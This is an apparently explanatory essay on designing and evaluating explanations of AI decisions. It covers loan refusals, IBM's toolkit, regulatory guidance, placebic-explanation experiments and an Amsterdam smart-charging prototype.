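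The second question is about a rule that isn't in the formula. Suppose the bank ignores missed payments after two years. If Nadia pays on time until then and keeps her job, she will have 5 years in the job and a clean record, and will score 70 on her present income. That is much better news than anything in the counterfactual explanation. An algorithm that varies the inputs one at a time wouldn't find this outcome. One that varies several at once might, but it couldn't show when her missed payments will expire, because that rule is in the code that prepares the data.

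To answer the third question, the bank has to give Nadia a contact and a deadline, and employ someone with the authority to change the decision. No explanation technique can supply these, though a counterfactual explanation might help her argue her case.

For the fourth question, the bank does need something like a counterfactual explanation, but the team now knows to calculate it with corrected data, account for the two-year rule and suggest only changes that an applicant can make. The bank could also print the formula in the letter, since it is short enough to serve as a built-in explanation. Nadia could then work out every number above with a calculator, but she still couldn't tell whether the bank had counted the right payments.

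The table compares the two approaches. The costs are rough guesses for a small project.

| | Guidance for data scientists | Design from users' needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | A model and the available techniques | A person with a goal and a gap in her knowledge |
| Who takes part | Often one data scientist | Users, designers and developers, and at a bank also lawyers and loan officers |
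| Output | A technique that runs on the model | Requirements for texts, screens and procedures, and sometimes for a technique |
| Cost | Hours to choose a technique, days to connect it | Weeks of recruiting, interviewing and testing |
| Skill needed | Programming and statistics | Interviewing and interface design, plus someone who can explain the model |
| What it misses | Needs that no technique can meet, and wrong guesses about the user | Unfaithful explanations, technical limits, and needs that nobody mentions |

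### Where data scientists' guidance is stronger

Speed is a serious advantage of IBM's tree. A data scientist can go through it in minutes and may have a first explanation the same day, while the hospital team had to interview clinicians before choosing a technique. Two people who give the same answers will also reach the same branch of the tree. Results from research on users' needs vary far more. In Obaidi's study, for example, the findings from the interviews and the survey overlapped only slightly.

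Every branch also ends in working code or a question mark, so the data scientist can see at once whether the toolkit provides that kind of explanation. Users' questions aren't limited to what a toolkit can explain, and the hospital's clinicians asked at least one that the engineers could answer only indirectly.

The most important advantage is that data scientists can check whether an explanation is faithful to the model, which interviews with applicants might never reveal. IBM's toolkit has included two measures for this since 2019, faithfulness and monotonicity. The basic faithfulness test is to change an input and see whether the output moves as the explanation implies. Replacing Nadia's 2 missed payments with the average of 0.5 raises her score by 15. Doing the same with her years in the job raises it by 4, and with her income by 2. All three changes match the attributions. A letter that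 gave her income as the main reason for the refusal would fail this test, even if every applicant in a workshop found it clear and helpful.

The toolkit has also led to a measured improvement in practice, which few participatory projects can show. Engineers at a semiconductor manufacturer wanted to predict the quality of chips during etching with a small decision tree they were comfortable reading. IBM's researchers used ProfWeight to transfer what a neural network had learned to such a tree, which improved the tree's performance by about 13%. An engineer then used the tree to decide which parts of the process to control more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. These users knew what kind of explanation they wanted and could ask for it in technical terms, which a refused loan applicant usually can't do.

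IBM also won a contest on explaining credit decisions, run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Its model had just two rules of three conditions each and was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. In the evaluation, data scientists who knew the field saw the explanations without the predictions and had to work out what the model would predict. Accuracy made up 70% of the score and speed 30%. This measured understanding directly, whereas the paediatricians in the child health study only rated drawings. But the participants were data scientists, and predicting a model's output is a different task from deciding whether to appeal against it.

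### Guidance that joins the two

Bell and colleagues wrote a playbook for technologists who have to comply with transparency laws. The technologist first lists the stakeholders and their goals, then defines the purpose of an explanation, and chooses a method last. Goals fall into six kinds: validity, trust, fairness, privacy, learning and support, and recourse, which means being able to act against an outcome. The technologist states the purpose as a user's question, using Liao's question bank. Nadia is an affected individual who wants recourse and asks what would have to change. A counterfactual explanation is therefore the natural method, so the playbook settles a choice that IBM's tree leaves open.

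The running example is a system used at Portugal's national employment agency to rate unemployed people's risk of remaining out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. Job counsellors see the SHAP factors that raised or lowered a person's score, and use them when deciding on help such as retraining. The developers considered explanations for practitioners, policymakers and counsellors, but not for the unemployed people. Bell and colleagues point out that someone rated low-risk might want to appeal because she believes she needs more help than the rating will get her.

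The developers hadn't used the playbook, so the case illustrates what it might have helped them catch but doesn't test it. Bell and colleagues also report that explanations from the method the developers chose made decision-makers more confident but their decisions somewhat worse.

The playbook assigns technologists most of the responsibility for transparency because they have the expertise and can provide it at the lowest cost. This argument is convincing for choosing a method, but less so for the earlier steps. A technologist can write "recourse" next to "applicant" without learning that half the applicants are disputing their records. The playbook recommends participatory design as a further step and cites the Freeletics paper for it, but a technologist could complete all four main steps alone.

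Wrong records and appeals do have a place in British guidance. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* is practical advice in three parts from the UK's data protection regulator and its national institute for AI. First published in 2020, it describes six types of explanation:

- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision
- **Responsibility:** who is accountable, and whom to ask for a review
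- **Data:** which data the organisation used, and how
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to avoid bias
- **Safety and performance:** how accurate and reliable the system is
- **Impact:** how the system may affect people and society

Feature attribution and counterfactual explanations are both types of rationale explanation. Nadia's question about her payments calls for a data explanation, and her request for a second look calls for a responsibility explanation. The organisation decides which types matter most before it builds the model, early enough to keep the necessary records, but it can do so without asking any applicants.

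A British lender should check the guidance's status before relying on it. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO has placed it under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. Under the Act, more permissive rules with safeguards replaced a general ban on fully automated decisions that have significant effects. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox (2026) explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

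The ICO then consulted on new draft guidance until 29 May. Inside Privacy (2026), a legal blog, reports that under the draft, organisations should avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works". The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected later in the year. In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the regulator's guidance on these subjects as forthcoming. The six types remain a good checklist in the meantime, but the 2020 text predates the current law.

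In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, the newest and most simply structured of these guides, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) advise practitioners to ask who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. They divide the people who need explanations into developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and the subjects of a decision. They compare numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools as ways to deliver an explanation. Nadia is the subject of a decision and has little technical knowledge, so a team following their tables would give her a counterfactual explanation in words.

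The "what" step is the weak one. Dhar and colleagues approach it mainly by sorting techniques by whether they explain one output or the whole model, whether they describe the model's behaviour or its internal mechanism, how much access they need and how much computing they use. This is close to IBM's taxonomy, so a team can complete the step by choosing a technique and still not know what the person needs to find out. According to their table of stakeholders, Nadia may want to contest the decision, but no technique in the next table would show her that the bank had counted the wrong payment.

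They demonstrate the process on an imagined hospital model that predicts which heart failure patients will need to come back within 30 days. The user is a clinician, the explanation has to support practical action, and the hospital has little money for it. They choose SHAP and suggest a ranked bar chart. But in their own table, which they say is only a starting point, they recommend the family of methods that includes SHAP for developers and validators, and counterfactual explanations for operators such as clinicians. The real hospital team in Liao's study went beyond a bar chart.

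The ethical notes that accompany each step are more useful. Dhar and colleagues observe that designing for the clinician leaves out the patient, and that a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor may need different things. They also warn that if earlier hospital stays partly reflect poverty, a chart that shows them as a neutral risk factor will hide the connection. A data scientist who followed only the technical steps could easily miss these points. The example doesn't include a real clinician, who might have raised some of them too.

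### Many frameworks, few tests

Teams have plenty of guidance to choose from. A 2025 scoping review by Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Cai and Doherty covered 73 XAI frameworks, and *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review of design principles. A team therefore needs some way to tell which guidance works.

There is little evidence to go on. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Frameworks in HCI* (2026), a review of frameworks across human-computer interaction, found that many papers offered no formal validation of the framework they proposed, and only a few gave readers direct instructions for using it. Some researchers test a framework indirectly, by using it to design something and then evaluating the result. One team did this with an explainable AI tool for a medical scenario, which it evaluated with 14 clinicians. If such a tool does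 well, the reason may be the framework or the skill of the designers.

The techniques at the ends of IBM's branches come from a field with the same problem. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gave a paper credit only if it tested the proposed method in an experiment with people. Some papers failed because they skipped the test on the grounds that their method was explainable by design. Others compared the method's output with labels that people had supplied earlier, but never showed anyone an explanation.

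A fair comparison of the two kinds of guidance would be quite easy to set up. Researchers could give two teams the same loan model and budget, then give one team IBM's tree and the other access to refused applicants. They would plant errors in some of the applicants' records, then count how many people noticed the error, how many correctly judged when to apply again, and how many of the explanations were faithful to the model.

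## A nutrition recommender and a charging station: whether explanations inform or only reassure

The methods in the earlier sections all assume that users will be better off if they get the explanations they say they want. But people can like an explanation and trust the system more because of it, yet learn nothing from it. In a survey, reassured users can give the same answers as well-informed ones. Malin Eiband, who helped develop the Freeletics process, also helped run an early experiment on this problem.

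### Trusting an empty explanation

The idea came from social psychology. Ellen Langer and her colleagues approached 120 people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), some an empty one ("because I have to make copies") and some none. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 94% agreed after the real reason, 93% after the empty one and 60% after none. Langer called the empty reason "placebic", after the placebo in a drug trial.

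Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a nutrition app. They invited 30 people with a background in IT to their lab in Munich and randomly split them into three groups of ten. One group got no explanations, one got empty ones and one got real ones.

Participants had to plan meals for their "mother", a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kg in three months and whose least favourite food was salad. The app was a mock-up with fixed suggestions and always recommended a salad for lunch, with two alternatives. The empty version asked for the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The real version said that the algorithm used them to calculate her calorie and nutritional needs, and also showed the system's certainty about a recommendation.

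Participants who received explanations, whether real or empty, reported higher trust than those who received none. For the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", the median answer on a five-point scale was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. On the other four trust questions, the two groups with explanations had the same median. Eight of the ten people who had read only empty explanations agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data, although the app had given them no information about that.

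The explanations may also have changed what people chose. Nobody in the group without explanations picked the salad, and all ten said this was because the mother disliked it. Four people in each of the other groups picked it.

Each group had only ten people, so the researchers described their results without running statistical tests. If the empty explanations had no effect and four of the 20 people in the first two groups would have chosen salad anyway, all four would land in the same group about 9% of the time, so chance could well have produced this result. The match between empty and real explanations is even less certain, because with four out of ten in each group, the true rates could easily differ by 30 percentage points or more. The experiment gives some reason to think that empty explanations can raise trust, but it can't establish that they work as well as real ones.

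Another problem is that the empty version made a promise as well as giving an empty reason. It told people that they would reach "the best result" with the recommended meal, since the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promise and ignored the reason.

### Later and larger tests

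Later experiments only partly agree. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert tested real and empty explanations with 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on a website that recommends maths exercises. In the real explanation, pupils read that an exercise matched their level, and saw an estimate of how many attempts it would take and how many other pupils had needed. In the empty one, they read that the website's algorithm had calculated the recommendation.

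Here the empty explanation didn't raise trust significantly compared with no explanation. Real explanations did better than both on a combined score that included competence, honesty and transparency, but not when the researchers asked pupils directly whether they trusted the recommendations. Some pupils noticed that the empty version explained nothing, and one complained that the site "just says calculated by the algorithm". But two pupils who had received no explanation believed they had received one.

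The pupils' behaviour looked more like the salad result. Both pupils given real explanations and those given empty ones accepted more recommendations than pupils given none. So an empty explanation may influence what people do even if it doesn't change how much they say they trust the system. This sample was also small, and the pupils had little to lose by accepting an easy exercise.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a much larger study with 189 people in the United States and measured learning as well as opinions. Participants chose the age at which invented people should start claiming Social Security, the American public pension, to get the most money over their lifetimes. They practised on ten cases, then took a test of ten more without help. After each practice case, everyone saw the right answer. One group also got an empty explanation, such as that filing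 at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". Another group got a useful one, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments.

| Group (63 people each) | Average error in practice, in years | Average error in the test, in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty explanation | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Useful explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 |

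People with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people with empty ones. Compared with the group without explanations, they earned significantly higher bonus payments, but their average error was not significantly smaller. The two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, so asking only about satisfaction would not have shown which explanations taught people anything.

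Empty explanations didn't make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanations did, which the researchers had expected. Satisfaction was instead related to how well people had done in the test. Since they saw their errors before filling in the survey, they may partly have been rating their own success.

This experiment also involved a somewhat different kind of explanation. Participants learned the rules of a pension system, whereas a user of the fitness app needs to know how the app treats her. The researchers think their findings apply best to software that teaches.

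Other studies differ on whether explanations raise trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations given as rules, pictures and ordinary language all raised people's trust in an optimisation system. But explanations don't always reassure people. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation never raised the trust that people reported, even in the worst system, and it lowered trust in the most accurate one.

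Eiband's team recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Otherwise they can't tell whether people responded to the content or just to the presence of text. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included such a comparison in a test of written explanations of a household's energy forecasts. Two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for people without technical knowledge. The explanations raised the models' confidence whatever they contained, didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and made the models less likely to spot an unreliable forecast. Since no people took part, the result is little more than a good reason to run the experiment with them.

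### Feeling that one understands

Hein and colleagues measured several of these outcomes separately in an online experiment with 293 people. Participants imagined using a weather app to decide whether to leave a friend's lemon tree on the balcony overnight, and a sleep app, connected to a ring, that advised them to get up half an hour earlier. One group saw only the forecast and the advice. A second also got a short text, for instance about how many degrees off the forecast might be. A third got similar information as a graph.

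The researchers measured "felt" understanding by asking people whether they had understood how the app worked. They measured actual understanding by asking people to pick the most accurate of four descriptions of the app.

| Outcome | Text compared with graph | Text compared with neither | Graph compared with neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt understanding | Higher with text | No significant difference | No significant difference |
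| Measured understanding | Higher with text | Higher with text | No significant difference |
| User experience overall | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | Higher with text | Not measured | Not measured |

The text improved people's knowledge of the apps, but it didn't make them feel significantly better informed than people who received no explanation. People's ratings of their own understanding averaged about 6 out of 7 overall, so the ratings had little room to rise. A team that relied on them might have dropped the text as useless.

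Satisfaction wasn't a good guide to knowledge either. It had no significant correlation with measured understanding (0.08, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), although people who were more satisfied with an explanation tended to feel that they understood the app (0.48). How well people felt they understood the app was only weakly related to their measured understanding (0.13).

People were clearly more satisfied with the text than with the graphs, by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale, although Hein's team had expected the opposite. People did find the versions of the apps with graphs more stimulating and novel than the versions without any explanation. The weather graph, which showed a range of possible temperatures, may have been hard to read, so a clearer graph might have scored higher.

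These results are limited because most participants were students. Nobody used the apps, so hypothetical bias may have affected the ratings. One multiple-choice question per app is also a rough measure of understanding, which weakens its correlations with other measures.

Still, the weak link between perceived and actual understanding fits a bias that psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. People tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated things, and they lower their estimate once they have to explain them. Chromik's doctoral thesis, *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (2021), argues that the same thing happens when people without a background in machine learning read explanations of AI systems.

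The evidence comes from experiments that Michael Chromik, Eiband and others published in 2021. Participants saw explanations of individual outputs, which weren't enough to show how the whole system behaved. According to Shymanski and colleagues' summary, people thought they understood the system but rated their understanding lower after taking a test on it.

The user of the fitness app could easily make this mistake. Suppose the app tells her that this week is light because last week was hard. The explanation is true and answers her question, so she may feel she knows how the app plans her training. If someone asks what will happen when she skips Thursday's session, she may realise that she has no idea, but until then she has no reason to ask for more explanation.

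### A cardboard charging point

The risk in these experiments is that an explanation reassures people without informing them. In an Amsterdam project with nearly the opposite result, drivers received accurate information about how a public charging point treated their cars, and many found the information a nuisance.

At the time, Amsterdam had 452 "smart" charging stations for electric cars, which charged faster when solar energy was available and more slowly when demand on the grid was high. The people behind the project worried that drivers might reject a system that slowed their charging for reasons they couldn't see. In 2019, ElaadNL, a Dutch knowledge institute for electric charging, and the design agency The Incredible Machine started work on a screen that would explain the charging decisions. The city and a research institute joined them.

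The designers interviewed five drivers about their needs and mapped how people usually charge a car. They then built a life-size cardboard charging point with a tablet on top and sockets for real connectors. The screen listed the rules that affected charging, such as priority for shared cars, and showed how much each rule was changing the speed. When a session ended, the driver got a "receipt" with the energy delivered and any rules that had changed during the session. The prototype was not connected to a real system, and a researcher changed the screens with a hidden remote control.

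The researchers took it to a fast-charging site in the middle of the Netherlands and asked visiting drivers to think aloud while they charged their cars with it. Nine people, seven of them men, took part over two days. An interview followed each trial. To find out what the experts wanted, the researchers analysed the project's documents, such as its funding proposal and list of requirements.

The experts believed that truthful information would let drivers judge whether the system was fair, which would help the public accept it. The drivers mostly wanted to plug in and leave. "I just want to charge," one said. Another didn't care about the current in amperes but wanted to know how full the battery was and how long the rest of the charge would take. Most of the drivers had trouble starting a session because they inserted the plug and swiped their card in the wrong order, and the explanations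 gave them more to read while they were trying to work it out.

Timing was part of the problem. One driver was very interested in how the system worked but would have preferred to read about it afterwards, since people in a city are usually on their way somewhere. Several drivers also mistook the rules for buttons. When they found out they couldn't change anything, some wondered why the screen showed the rules at all.

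Most drivers didn't mind that software was making the decisions, but several objected to the rule about shared cars, which none of them drove. Some accepted the environmental reason for the rule, and one worried that politicians would take it further. The explanation worked for this rule, because the drivers understood what the system was doing, and some of them liked it less as a result. That may be a problem for a project that wants acceptance, but an honest explanation of an unpopular rule should have this effect.

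A test with nine drivers and a cardboard prototype can't show how the public would react. Some of the burden came from ordinary design faults, a few of which the designers fixed between the two days, for instance by replacing amperes with kilowatts. Drivers at a fast charger may be in more of a hurry than those parking overnight on their own street. Two of the researchers who ran the evaluation had also advised the designers, although their criticism of the result suggests they weren't too lenient.

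Nobody tested how much the drivers understood, either. How clear a driver finds the screen may not reflect how well she can explain why her car is charging slowly.

### Testing what people can do

A team that wants to know whether its explanations inform people has to give them tasks that require using the information. These could test whether people can predict what the system will do, correct it when it is wrong, and make a sensible decision. The tasks below are made up.

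| Ability | User of the fitness app | Driver at the charging point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict | You rate two sessions as too hard. How will next week's plan change? | A shared car plugs in next to you. What happens to your charging speed? |
| Correct | The plan counts a workout you never did. Do you notice, and can you fix it? | The screen lists your shared car as a private one. Do you notice, and whom do you tell? |
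| Decide | Your knee hurts. Do you do tomorrow's session, change it or skip it? | You have to leave in an hour. Do you stay or look for a faster charger? |

Being able to predict what a system will do isn't enough to use it well. Someone may correctly predict that the app will schedule a hard session and then do it on an injured knee. Shymanski's team cite an argument by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that neither people's opinions nor their scores on a test about the system reliably show how well they will work with it.

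The details of the evaluation matter too:

- **An empty version.** One group should get text of about the same length that contains no information. It shouldn't contain a promise either, as the text in the nutrition app did.
- **Some wrong outputs.** Otherwise, people who trust the system blindly will get a perfect score.
- **Ratings before and after.** If people rate their understanding much lower after the tasks, they had probably overrated it.
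- **A chance to ignore the explanation.** Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, were surprised by how little time many participants spent on the explanations in their online study. A test that makes everyone read carefully will overstate how much an explanation helps.
- **Enough people.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in errors from 40% to 20% of users, a team needs about 80 people in each group.

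A small company may not be able to find 240 people for three groups, but it can still give the tasks to ten users and watch where they go wrong. Such a small test is useful for finding faults in an explanation, though it provides little evidence that the explanation works. It would fit naturally into the last stage of Eiband's process, which checks users' mental models against the target.

The team should still ask people what they like. Hein and colleagues point out that people's experience of an app may determine whether they use it at all, and an explanation can't help someone who has deleted the app. If people like the useful explanation and the empty one equally, the company loses nothing by choosing the useful one.

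Tests like these also make misuse easier to detect. An empty explanation takes almost no effort to write, and a company could use one to calm its customers without telling them anything. That would be a deceptive "dark pattern" of the kind Chromik, Eiband and colleagues described in 2019, and Chromik names deception through placebic explanations as a risk. A satisfaction survey might not reveal that an explanation is empty, but a prediction task probably would, because people who had read the explanation would do no better than people who had read nothing.

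Eiband and colleagues suggest that an empty explanation could serve as a placeholder while an app is still collecting data about a new user. Ooge and colleagues advise against this because it could make a platform seem less honest, although their evidence is only a lower median in a small group. Designers could just as easily write a truthful placeholder, such as "We don't know much about you yet, so this plan is based on your age and goal."

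### A say in the system

A participatory designer could object that all of these tests measure the wrong thing. The Norwegian metalworkers learned about computer systems so that they could bargain over them. On this view, taking part in design can be valuable even if the final explanation teaches the average user very little.

Whether a charging point should serve a shared car before a private one is a political question, and a driver can fully understand the rule and still think it unfair. The researchers concluded that transparency should be a conversation between experts and citizens in which citizens can object and be heard. The drivers had little hope of being heard. Most said they would look for another charging point if they disagreed with the system, and one said they would complain on Twitter.

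This is a strong reply, but the tests are still necessary. People need to understand a rule before they can argue about it effectively. Some of the drivers wondered what counted as a shared car and who decided, and a public meeting on the rule would go badly if nobody there knew. Participation, like explanation, can also reassure people without giving them anything. For example, a company might hold a workshop, thank everyone for their ideas and then build what it had already planned.

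A team can check for that too by recording what participants asked for, what changed as a result and who had the final say. In the Amsterdam project, the designers improved the screen after the first five drivers had tried it, but the rule about shared cars wasn't open to discussion at the charging point. Even when participants do change something, only the dozen people in the room have that power. The thousands who use the system later get only the explanation, so it still matters whether they can understand it.
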